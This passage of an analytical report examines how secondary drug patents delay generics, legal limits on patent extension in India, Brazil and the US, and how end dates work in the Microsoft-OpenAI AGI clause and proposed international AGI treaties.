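Comparing 6,572 applications for secondary patents on 267 drugs, she estimated that one more patent delays the first generic by 10.6 months. These drugs had an average of 3.4 secondary patents each by the time a generic arrived, so the delay per drug is

10.6 months × 3.4 = 36 months

Her estimate has changed a lot between versions of the paper. Gupta (2020) put the delay at over two years.

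| Version | Applications | Delay per patent | Secondary patents per drug | Delay per drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,723 | 18.3 months | 2.7 | Over 4 years |
| 2023 | 6,572 | 10.6 months | 3.4 | 3 years |

The 2021 total is higher because the estimated delay per patent was longer, even though that version counted fewer patents per drug. By 2023, Gupta had matched many more applications to drugs and changed the set she used to measure leniency. The estimated delay per patent then fell by about two fifths.

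A change this large is unsurprising because the method is imprecise. The standard error in the 2023 version implies a 95% range of about 2 to 20 months per patent, or half a year to five and a half years per drug. The estimates in all three versions fall within that range.

The 2023 figure of three years is more plausible than the 2021 figure of four. In 2021 the average drug got a generic after 13.3 years, and its main protection ended after 11.1. If later patents added four years, generics would have arrived after about nine years without them, almost two years before the main protection ended. But only 15% of drugs in the 2023 sample got a generic before their main protection ended. Even three years looks slightly high, because it implies that almost none of the delay was for commercial reasons.

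The estimate also applies only to patents that a lenient examiner would grant and a strict one would refuse. Gupta thinks these are weaker than average, which would make her figure too low. On the other hand, multiplying by 3.4 assumes that each patent adds as much as the one before, but two patents that expire on the same day may delay a rival little more than one does.

### How the findings fit together

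Gupta's three years and the stable average are compatible. The average measures how long drugs went without a generic after companies had added patents and rivals had challenged them. Gupta estimates how much sooner generics would have come without the added patents. Suppose drugs once had 13 years without a generic, and more aggressive challenges would have cut that to ten. If extra patents add three years, the average stays at 13, but buyers wait three years longer than they would without those patents.

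An unweighted average also gives a minor drug as much weight as a blockbuster. Suppose nine drugs with annual sales of $100 million each face generic competition on time, while a tenth with annual sales of $10 billion faces it six years late. The average delay is about seven months, but weighted by sales it is about five and a half years.

The best-selling chemical drugs do not seem to have the longest delays. Gupta found that drugs with larger markets got generics sooner after the main protection ended. But the stable average leaves out biologics, which make up 2% of American prescriptions but almost half of net spending on drugs. Frakes and Wasserman calculated an average effective term of 18.6 years for the 20 biologics for which the FDA had approved a biosimilar. The terms ranged from 13 years for the eye drug Eylea to 29 years for the anaemia drug Epogen.

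Patents only partly explain why biologics keep their markets about five years longer. The United States had no short approval route for biosimilars until 2010, about two decades after Epogen went on sale. The law also gives new biologics 12 years of exclusivity. Most biologics still have no biosimilar, so 18.6 years is probably too low for biologics as a whole.

The table adds who paid for each study or employed its authors.

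| Study | Drugs | Main result | Funding or employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and Kresh (University of Akron) | 131 chemical drugs | 13.35 years; no correlation with patent counts | University research centre; no outside funder named |
| Feldman | 236 top sellers | 18.4 or 19.7 years | Partly Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports lower drug prices |
| Gupta | 431 chemical drugs | 13.1 years; later patents add about 3 for drugs that have them | Business-school research centres |
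| Durvasula and Ouellette | Chemical drugs approved since 1985 | Stable average despite more patents | Stanford; no conflicts of interest declared |
| USPTO | 25 medicines | About 3 to 16 years | The agency that grants the patents |
| Frakes and Wasserman | 20 biologics with an approved biosimilar | 18.6 years | US National Institutes of Health |

Two or three years is a reasonable estimate for a chemical drug with secondary patents. Nobody has yet produced a comparable estimate for biologics.

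### Lietzan's objection

Each estimate depends on what counts as the same product. Erika Lietzan, a law professor who used to represent drug companies, thinks writers on evergreening have not made this clear. Like the drug industry, she argues that a patent on a new formulation does not prolong the old patent, so a company whose patients choose the new formulation keeps its customers without extending its right. Durvasula and Ouellette cite her 2019 article, *The “Evergreening” Metaphor in Intellectual Property Scholarship*, as a defence of growing patent portfolios. On this view, each patent protects a real improvement that a company needs to pay for.

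The objection about definitions is valid against any study that treats successive versions of a drug as one long monopoly. AstraZeneca's protection for Nexium, for instance, did not stop rivals from copying Prilosec. But Gupta measures when the first generic of the original drug arrives and leaves out later brands such as Prozac Weekly, so the delay she finds affects the product that Lietzan says rivals are free to copy.

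Durvasula and Ouellette tested the claim that more patents reflect more innovation. For chemical drugs approved between 1985 and 2014, they found no link between the number of patents on a drug and various measures of its quality or research costs. This is evidence against the claim, although the measures are crude and could miss small improvements. Gupta found some support for the claim, because drugs with more novel molecules got longer extensions. But in a companion study of biologics, Frakes and Wasserman found signs that companies time their secondary filings to prolong protection, which is hard to explain if they simply file whenever they invent something.

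### What the delay costs buyers

Hemphill and Sampat give the example of a drug with sales of $1 billion a year. If generics would take 80% of the market at a 40% discount, a year's delay costs buyers

$1 billion × 0.8 × 0.4 = $320 million

Feldman estimates that monopoly time past the core patents cost $53.6 billion, an average of $42 million per drug for each extra year. Gupta's estimate is $52.6 billion for 355 drugs, or $148.3 million per drug, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *$52.6 Billion*. The totals are close only by coincidence, since the studies cover different sets of drugs.

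Both figures are probably too low. Under Hemphill and Sampat's assumptions, a yearly cost of $42 million corresponds to a drug with sales of about $130 million, which is small for a top seller. Gupta's total leaves out biologics, including Humira.

Most of this money passes from buyers to drug companies and is not lost to society. Hemphill and Sampat cite a study of blood-pressure drugs sold between 2000 and 2008, which found that consumers gained $42 billion from patent challenges and producers lost $32.5 billion. The net gain was $9.5 billion, before counting any effect on research.

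The extra income seems to pay for some research. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Gupta estimates that the longer monopolies increased clinical trials by 21% to 69%. But her paper describes the resulting increase in new drugs as minimal. It estimates that consumers lost $3.6 billion to $12.2 billion to monopoly pricing for each additional molecule approved, more than the highest common estimates of what a new drug costs to develop.

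### The Senate evidence of November 2026

The dispute over patent counts resumed at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on drug prices on 17 November 2026. Merith Basey, head of the campaign group Patients For Affordable Drugs Now, testified that 74% of the drug patents granted between 2005 and 2015 covered medicines that companies were already selling. She cited this as evidence of abuse, in support of bills to restrict drug patents.

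Six days later the IP Policy Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Akron's law school, sent the committee a reply. It cited Morris and Kresh's study, the stable average of 13 to 14 years, and the patent office's conclusion that neither patent counts nor expiry dates reliably predict when rivals will launch. Morris had co-written one of the policy briefs enclosed with the reply, so her study is not independent support for the institute's position.

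The institute is right that the 74% figure does not measure delay, since a generic maker can often avoid a patent on a new use. But it goes too far in using the stable average to argue that patents have little effect on when generics arrive. In Gupta's sample, 34 drugs got their first generic in the same month that a later patent or exclusivity expired. That timing suggests the later protection had been keeping generics out.

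Basey and the institute also disagreed about Stelara, a biological drug for immune diseases. Basey said biosimilars would probably have arrived sooner under a bill that limits how many linked patents a company can use in a lawsuit. The institute replied that Stelara had no patent thicket, because its maker, Janssen, sued Amgen over only six patents. That is a fair answer about the bill, but buyers still had to wait 14 months after the FDA approved Amgen's biosimilar in October 2023. Under a settlement with Janssen, it went on sale on 1 January 2025.

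## Legal rules that limit extension

Legislatures and courts have tried to limit extensions by refusing weak patents, capping how long a patent lasts, and restricting how its owner may enforce it. Patent holders have worked around several of these rules, but a few of the rules have remained effective for years.

### India's test for new forms of old drugs

For decades India granted patents on ways of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, so its generic makers could copy foreign drugs. World Trade Organization rules required it to grant drug patents from 2005. Parliament complied but added section 3(d) to the Patents Act. Unlike American law, this section denies a patent on a new form of a known substance unless the new form improves on the substance's "known efficacy". Salts, crystal forms and similar variants count as the same substance unless they differ significantly in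 efficacy.

Novartis tested the rule with its leukaemia drug Glivec. It had patented the active ingredient in many countries in the early 1990s, but could not do so in India. In 1998 it applied there for a patent on the crystal form used in the finished drug. While the application was pending, India gave Novartis temporary exclusive marketing rights, which the company used to get court orders against some generic makers. Novartis charged $2,666 a month, 10 to 15 times the generic price.

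The patent office rejected the application in January 2006. Novartis asked a court to strike down section 3(d) as too vague and lost in 2007. It also appealed the rejection, and India's Supreme Court ruled against it on 1 April 2013. Novartis had shown that the crystal form flowed better, was more stable and absorbed less moisture, and that rats took up more of the drug from it. The judges held that a medicine's efficacy means how well it treats disease. Better flow and stability help the manufacturer, and Novartis had not shown that higher uptake made the treatment work better.

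The United States granted a patent on the same crystal form. US protection for the ingredient ended in July 2015, and the first generic arrived in February 2016 under a settlement, so the later patent probably gave Novartis about seven more months of exclusivity. In India, the crystal-form patent would have been the only patent on the drug and would have run until 2018. Even if it had been granted, generic makers that were selling copies before 2005 could have continued if they paid a reasonable royalty.

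Feroz Ali and colleagues reported in 2018 that 72% of the drug patents India granted between 2009 and 2016 (1,654 of 2,293) were secondary. They saw this as a failure of the safeguards. But the share alone does not show how many grants were mistakes, because a secondary patent is lawful if the company proves better efficacy.

Bhaven Sampat and Kenneth Shadlen compared patent applications for the same inventions in several countries and concluded in 2017 that India's special rule, section 3(d), was not the main influence on which ones succeeded. A year later, they found that examiners were citing section 3(d) far more often than in its early years, though usually alongside ordinary objections such as obviousness. Examiners had also begun to cite it against primary patents, which it was never meant to block.

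Companies still apply for such patents, and the result can depend on whether anyone objects. In March 2023 the office refused Johnson & Johnson a patent on a salt of its tuberculosis drug bedaquiline after two former patients opposed it. The earlier patent expired that July. But Novartis obtained a further patent on its heart drug Entresto in December 2022, a month before the earlier one expired, and the office did not revoke the new patent until September 2025. India has kept Section 3(d) despite two decades of complaints from the US government, but a patent granted by mistake can still threaten rivals for years.

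### Brazil's ten-year guarantee

Brazil's 1996 patent law protected inventions for 20 years from filing and guaranteed at least ten years from grant. Like the American adjustment for slow examination, the guarantee compensated owners for delay, but it applied mostly regardless of who had caused the delay. A patent granted 14 years after filing lasted until year 24. The Brazilian patent office was so slow that many patents, especially those on drugs, received extra time.

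In May 2021 Brazil's Supreme Court struck down the guarantee by nine votes to two. Justice Dias Toffoli reasoned that the constitution allows inventors only a temporary privilege, and that under the guarantee nobody could know when a patent would end until the patent office granted it. Rivals could not plan their entry, and the longer the office took, the longer the public paid monopoly prices. He also relied on free competition and the right to health, during a pandemic that was straining the public health service. Applicants already had some protection while they waited, because once granted a patent they could claim damages for earlier copying.

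The court then voted eight to three to let most patent owners keep the extra time they had already been granted. Patents on medicines and medical equipment lost the extra years immediately, as did patents whose extra term was already in dispute in court. More than 3,000 health patents were affected. Justice Stevens had called it unfair to shorten a patent after granting it, and the Brazilian judges accepted that unfairness where the delay affected people's health.

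Drug companies responded to the 2021 ruling by asking judges to extend individual patents. They argued that the ruling had ended automatic extensions but not compensation for delays that the patent office had caused. Novo Nordisk made this argument for semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice rejected it in December 2025, and the patent expired in March 2026. The ruling has therefore held even for one of the world's most valuable drugs, although the industry can still ask Brazil's Congress for a capped adjustment like the American one.

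### Cheaper challenges to granted patents

Since 2012, challengers have been able to ask the US patent office to reconsider a patent it has granted, instead of going to court. Three of the office's judges conduct this inter partes review and normally decide within about 18 months. The challenger need only show that the patent is more likely than not invalid, while a court requires clear and convincing evidence. A review tends to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a lawsuit. Biosimilar makers used these reviews to defeat the three Humira dosing patents in 2017.

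Patent owners first tried to avoid the reviews. In 2018 the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that only a court may cancel a patent. In September 2017 Allergan transferred the patents on its eye drug Restasis to the Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe, paid the tribe $13.75 million and licensed the patents back. The tribe then claimed that, as a sovereign government, it was immune from review. An appeals court rejected the claim in July 2018.

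The patent office restricted access to patent review in 2025. Its director may refuse a petition for review without considering whether the patent is valid, and challengers cannot appeal the refusal. In February the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had limited such refusals. By June the office was refusing some petitions because the patent had been in force for more than six years, which it thought gave the owner "settled expectations". In October a new director, John Squires, took over the decisions himself. He also proposed rules that would generally protect a patent from review once it had survived a challenge, even one by a different company. The office accepted about two thirds of petitions in 2024, but by the end of 2025 it was refusing most of them.

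The six-year limit is especially hard on generic makers. Suppose the patent office grants a patent on a new active ingredient four years after filing, and the FDA approves the drug seven and a half years after the grant. A generic maker must wait another four years before it can submit an application that challenges the patent, which is eleven and a half years after the grant. Secondary patents are easier to challenge within the limit because companies often obtain them later.

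Inter partes review had worked for more than a decade, but officials were able to narrow it without a vote in Congress because the law left access to their discretion. Many challengers have turned instead to re-examination, an older procedure in which they submit evidence and then have almost no further role.

### Generics for unpatented uses

A skinny label is a generic drug label that leaves out a patented use. Pharmacists may still dispense the generic for that use, because state substitution laws apply regardless of the patient's diagnosis. Skinny labels therefore allow more competition than their wording suggests, and brand-name companies have tried hard to stop them.

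Novo Nordisk tried to prevent generic makers of its diabetes drug Prandin from using a skinny label, which leaves out patented uses. The FDA decides what a generic's label must omit by relying on the company's own summary of its patent, called the use code. Novo's patent covered Prandin only in combination with another drug, but in 2009 the company changed its use code to cover diabetes treatment in general. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a generic maker sued over a patent could ask a court to correct an overbroad use code.

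Companies also sued generic makers for inducement, or actively encouraging others to infringe a patent. GSK won $235 million from Teva over a heart drug, even though Teva had removed the uses that GSK's codes identified. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (2026) explains that the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict partly because Teva's press releases had called its product a generic version of the brand. Inducement claims then became a "key vehicle" for attacking skinny labels, according to *High Court's Hikma Decision Reshapes 'Skinny Label' Suits* (Ainsworth, Milliken and Adams, 2026).

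*Hikma v. Amarin* tested the limits of such claims. In 2012 the FDA approved Amarin's drug Vascepa for patients with very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. Hikma applied to sell a copy and defeated the patents on that use. In 2019 Amarin won approval for a more common use, reducing cardiovascular risk in patients already taking statins, and obtained two patents on it. Hikma left that use off its label and launched its copy in 2020.

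Amarin sued soon afterwards. It pointed out that Hikma called its product "generic Vascepa" and that it quoted sales figures for the brand that included the patented use. Hikma's patient leaflet also mentioned side effects in people with heart disease, and its label did not warn against the patented use. The Federal Circuit let the case proceed because a doctor could plausibly read all this as encouragement to prescribe the drug for the patented use.

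On 4 June 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Jackson wrote that the question was whether Hikma had actively encouraged the patented use, and that it was not enough that doctors might interpret its statements that way. The law required Hikma's label to match Amarin's apart from the omitted use, and describing a generic as equivalent to the brand was truthful and normal in the industry. She refused to put generic makers "between a rock and a hard place" by treating compliance with the law as evidence against them (Fed Circuit Blog, 2026).

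It is too early to know how brand-name companies will respond. On 15 July 2026, the Federal Circuit withdrew its 2024 opinion in *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc* and returned the case to the trial court. A brand-name company can presumably still sue if a generic maker's salespeople recommend the patented use. Ainsworth and colleagues say the decision leaves the outer limits of inducement open.

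Amarin paid for the research that supported Vascepa's new use, but the ruling makes its patents on that use hard to enforce against a generic sold for the old one. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies may therefore study fewer new uses of existing drugs. This objection is stronger than most other objections to limits on secondary patents, because a new use can help patients whom the original approval did not cover.

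### Five bills in Congress

Five bills in Congress would restrict enforcement of drug patents, product switching, payments for delay or what companies tell regulators. None was law on 4 December 2026, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In a letter on 4 December, C4IP (2026) urged congressional leaders to keep all five out of any year-end package. Coke Morgan Stewart, the group's president and the former acting director who narrowed access to patent reviews, signed the letter.

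The table draws partly on IPO's *IP Legislation Tracker* (2026) and Congress Docket's *Preserve Access to Affordable Generics and Biosimilars Act* (2025). IPO is an association of patent owners that opposes the ETHIC Act and S. 1040.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| ETHIC Act (S. 2276) | Let an owner sue a rival over only one patent in each group linked by terminal disclaimers | In committee; House hearing on 4 June 2026 |
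| Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act (S. 1041) | Cap certain patents in lawsuits against biosimilar makers | Passed the Senate on 21 July 2026 |
| Drug Competition Enhancement Act (S. 1040) | Ban product switching that impedes generics | Left Senate committee in April 2025 |
| Preserve Access to Affordable Generics and Biosimilars Act (S. 1096) | Presume that payments for delay are illegal | Left Senate committee in April 2025 |
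| Medication Affordability and Patent Integrity Act (S. 2658) | Require companies to give the FDA and the patent office consistent information | Left Senate committee in summer 2026; House version introduced on 2 December |

#### One patent from each linked group

The *Eliminating Thickets to Increase Competition Act* (ETHIC Act; U.S. Congress, 2025) targets near-duplicate patents. If an owner sued a generic or biosimilar maker over one patent in a group linked by disclaimers, it could never sue the same company over another patent in that group. This would stop some of the repeated lawsuits that generic makers of Myrbetriq faced, if disclaimers linked the patents involved.

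Suppose disclaimers link the ten patents in the earlier example, each with a 30% chance of surviving, in two groups of five. If the outcomes are independent, the bill would cut the chance that at least one patent survives from 97% to 51%. If all the patents in a group survive or fail together, the chance is already 51%, and the bill would mainly save legal costs.

IPPI (2026), the University of Akron centre that wrote to the Senate in November, argues that a linked group of patents already works like a single patent with many claims. If so, the bill would barely change the owner's odds in court. IPPI's better objection is that the owner would have to choose a patent when it sues, before the exchange of evidence shows which claims the rival's product infringes. Courts usually make owners narrow their cases in stages. Congress could meet this objection by letting the owner choose later.

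IPPI also predicts that companies would avoid disclaimers by arguing to examiners that their later patents are not obvious variants of earlier ones. Some of those patents would then run for their full term, so a rule meant to weaken protection could lengthen it.

IPWatchdog's *Consumer, Patient Groups Push for Fast Markup of ETHIC Act* (2026) reports that consumer and patient groups supporting the bill want it to go further by ending every patent in a linked group when a court invalidates one. The patent office proposed a similar rule in May 2024 but withdrew it that December. Under such a rule, a rival would need to defeat only one patent per group, which would greatly reduce the value of near-duplicates, but the rule could also end a valid patent because of a flaw in another.

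#### A cap on patents against biosimilars

S. 1041 has made the most progress, but its effect would be small. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) limits an originator to 20 patents of certain kinds in a lawsuit against a biosimilar maker. A patent counts towards the cap only if the originator filed for it more than four years after the drug's approval, or if it covers a manufacturing process the originator does not use. Patents on methods of treatment never count. A judge may raise the cap for good cause, and a biosimilar maker benefits only if it completes every step of the patent dance.

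The cap would probably have had little effect on Humira. AbbVie's first lawsuit against Amgen involved only ten patents, and the three dosing patents covered methods of treatment. Even if each of 20 patents had only an independent 10% chance of surviving, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Grassley, Durbin Bill to Lower Drug Costs Passes Senate Unanimously* (2026) calls the cap "a reasonable limit" that preserves the incentive to develop new biologics. C4IP calls it arbitrary, while Robertson's *US Senate targets 'patent thickets,' but supporters say it isn't enough* (2026) reports that some advocates find it too limited.

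The Senate also passed an earlier version in July 2024, but it never became law. According to Axios (2024), Cornyn cited an official estimate that the bill would save $1.8 billion, which is little more than one month of Humira's American sales in 2022. Both S. 1041 and the ETHIC Act would apply only to biosimilars and generics whose makers seek approval after the law takes effect, so makers with pending applications would gain nothing.

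#### Switching and paid delay

S. 1040 would make some product switches a specific competition offence, enforced by the FTC. The law firm McCarter & English says the bill would forbid a company to withdraw the original drug when it launches a follow-on, or to market the new version in ways that disadvantage generics. The bill could therefore cover soft switches, which courts have usually allowed. C4IP objects that it might punish real improvements. The bill covers drugs that have a generic rival or will soon have one, according to Crowell & Moring (2025), so companies might respond by switching patients earlier. The 2024 bill originally included a ban on switching, but its sponsors dropped it after drug makers objected strongly.

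S. 1096 would shift the burden of proof, which the Supreme Court left with the FTC in 2013, to the companies that settle. A settlement would be presumed illegal if the generic maker received "anything of value" and agreed to delay or limit its product. The companies would have to justify it and could face penalties of up to three times the value received. C4IP argues that fewer companies would settle and that buyers might wait longer for a court to decide. It cites the multiple sclerosis drug Aubagio. Settlements let generic versions enter in 2023, although some of the drug's patents ran until 2034. As with AndroGel, an entry date before patent expiry does not by itself show that buyers gained. Earlier versions of the bill also exempted settlements that gave the generic maker only an agreed entry date.

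California passed a law creating a similar presumption in 2019. The generic makers' trade association sued to stop it, which makes sense because generic makers profit from these payments too. A federal judge barred the state from applying the presumption to settlements made outside California.

#### Consistent statements to two agencies

S. 2658 addresses contradictions between what companies tell the FDA and what they tell the patent office. A company may want to persuade the FDA that a new formulation is much like an old one, so that it needs fewer tests, while telling the patent office that the difference is inventive. In 2021 the Federal Circuit refused to enforce a patent on an adrenaline injection because the company, Belcher, had told the FDA that the injection's acidity range was old but told the patent office that the range was critical. The court acted only after Belcher had sued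 a rival, whereas a duty to disclose could reveal such contradictions before the office grants the patent.

The Senate health committee approved the bill by 16 votes to 6, while several other health bills passed without opposition (McDermott+, 2026). C4IP warns that the bill lacks safeguards to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate deception, and that companies could lose valid patents over errors. This is a reasonable objection to the penalties but not to disclosure itself. Jill Tokuda introduced the House version on 2 December, leaving about a month for it to pass (LegiList, *HR 11198*, 2026).

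## End dates in AI contracts and treaty proposals

No law gives anyone an exclusive right to develop AGI, so no legislature or court has had to decide when such a right should end. The closest real case is Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, which was due to end when OpenAI built AGI. The two companies rewrote that contract twice between October 2025 and April 2026. Several published proposals go much further and would give one international project a monopoly on advanced AI, or stop everyone from building it for a time. They differ widely in how the arrangement would end.

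### A licence that ended at AGI

Microsoft's exclusivity was narrower than a patent. It stopped other companies from licensing OpenAI's models, but Google, Anthropic and anyone else could build and sell their own.

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It planned instead to license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Its contract with Microsoft became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft's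 licence would not cover it (CryptoSlate, *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*).

Unlike a patent, which expires on a date that anyone can work out, Microsoft's rights were to end when a particular event happened. OpenAI would decide whether it had happened, and stood to gain from ending the rights. The definition of that event was also open to argument, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a system outperforms people at "most" valuable work.

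The companies later tried a financial test in a 2023 agreement, according to a December 2024 news report quoted by Willison. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, since OpenAI could not end the licence until it could pay those investors in full. But someone would still have had to judge how much the systems could earn.

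Microsoft reportedly remained worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025). Microsoft had by then invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI.

### Two new bargains in six months

The table shows how the main terms changed.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
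|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to models and products | Pre-AGI systems only | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Until AGI | Until AGI | None |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, but an expert panel must confirm it | The announced terms no longer depend on it |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until AGI | Until the panel confirms AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

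In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that can still issue ordinary shares. SoftBank and other investors had made part of their funding conditional on the change. According to Nolan, the negotiations with Microsoft took nearly a year and were the main obstacle. Microsoft could therefore ask for a longer licence in return for supporting the change.

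Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, Microsoft's rights to models and products now run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. If OpenAI built AGI in mid-2028, Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's best models four and a half years longer than under the old terms. Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI on its own, a stake of about 27% in OpenAI worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services.

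Microsoft made concessions too. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and let OpenAI develop products with other companies, sell to US national security customers on any cloud and release some models openly. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. Zeus Kerravala, an analyst quoted by Nolan, thought Microsoft had traded exclusivity over computing, which it was struggling to provide anyway, for "technological certainty and long-term IP access". But Microsoft kept the more valuable exclusivity, as other companies' software could still reach OpenAI's models only through Azure.

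That arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to use large numbers of Amazon's own AI chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not go to court. In a joint statement on 27 February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the exclusive licence, the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged.

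Two months later the companies ended the exclusivity. OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment on 27 April that lets it sell all its products on any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has to share revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives that share as 20%. The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

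Each side gave up a chance of doing better. If the panel had confirmed AGI in 2028, OpenAI would have stopped owing a share of new revenue under the October terms, but under the April terms it owes one for two more years, unless it reaches the cap first. If AGI had taken until 2035, Microsoft would have collected a share for five years longer under the October terms.

Bargaining thus lengthened Microsoft's right but ended its exclusivity. Exclusivity cost OpenAI far more than letting Microsoft use its models until 2032, because only exclusivity stopped OpenAI from selling them to others, and Amazon's offer showed how much those sales might be worth. Microsoft could accept losing exclusivity once it had secured long-term access and a large shareholding. In the quarter it reported on in October 2026, it earned about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, nearly 11% of its revenue, according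 to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). The article adds that the make-up of this revenue is unclear, so the licence may account for only part of it.

The case is encouraging about exclusivity, but OpenAI had a rich outside partner to turn to. If a treaty allowed only one AGI developer, governments that wanted better terms would have no other developer to approach.

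### A consortium with no end date

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international institution as the only place in the world where anyone may legally develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing, with a suggested limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). MAGIC would first build provably safe systems no more capable than existing ones. If that worked, it would slowly make them more capable; otherwise, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

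These rules govern how fast MAGIC may advance, and the proposal has no date or condition for letting anyone else in. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion paper, would allow MAGIC to build powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. The ban on everyone else would remain. MAGIC would also regulate outside developers working below the banned level, or certify their regulators. Its scientists would have to sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they left.

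The missing end date may be deliberate, since the danger that justifies a monopoly might not pass by any particular year. Hausenloy and colleagues also openly leave the legal details for later. Still, a government that joined would not know whether it was giving up advanced AI development for ten years or permanently.

### Forethought's interim treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a deadline in a plain-English draft treaty for a project it calls Intelsat for AGI. The original Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The note's author calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but the draft is specific enough to check how the arrangement would end.

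The treaty would create an interim arrangement. Members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever came sooner. AGI here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met this definition.

The monopoly would last longer than five years, because it would begin when the treaty took effect. If the project started in 2028 and built AGI in 2032, the deadline would be 2037, nine years after the start. If AGI took until 2042, the deadline would be the fixed year, 2045, 17 years after the start. The fixed year is useful because without it, a dispute over whether AGI existed could postpone the deadline indefinitely.

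Votes follow shares in the project.

| Shareholder | Share | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding countries, together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that obey the project's limits | 10% | Not clearly stated for non-members |
| Later members, including companies | Up to 23% | Countries only |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any amendment but would normally need allies to pass one. If every share carried a vote, it would need about 15 more percentage points, and the other eight founders together would have barely enough to supply them.

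But companies' shares carry no votes, and the draft does not specify whether the two thirds refers to all shares or only to voting shares. The United States could amend the treaty on its own, including the deadline, if only voting shares count, all countries' shares can vote, and companies buy the full 23%. It would then hold 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%. Elsewhere in the same note, the proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

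The draft also has no clause for what happens if members fail to agree on a replacement in time, and does not list the replacement among the major decisions. The United States could block the replacement if it counted as an amendment, or adopt it alone with its 52% if it counted as an ordinary decision.

The monopoly would probably not lapse automatically at the deadline. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a treaty ends as its own text provides or when all the parties consent. A deadline for making new arrangements is not clearly an end date for the old ones, so members who liked the interim terms could argue that these stayed in force. Similarly, the original Intelsat's 1964 interim agreement set a goal of permanent arrangements by the start of 1970, but it applied until those took effect in February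 1973.

Other countries would have some protection that does not depend on votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Nobody could use the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These powers would give the smaller founders something to bargain with if the deadline passed without a new treaty.

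### Limits that apply to everyone

Other proposals would restrict all developers instead of giving one of them a monopoly. Nobody would earn monopoly profits from such a limit, but governments would still have to decide when to lift it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

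They leave the exact test open but suggest several conditions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods worked for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and there would have to be a cautious, globally monitored AI project.

Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They still prefer to end the pause when a condition is met rather than on a set date, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could end a long halt early if the problem proved easier than expected. That is a good argument if the people judging the conditions want the right answer. The agreement's executive council would at first include only the United States and China, so that it could respond quickly.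 If lifting the halt needed both votes, either country could keep it in place for reasons unrelated to safety.

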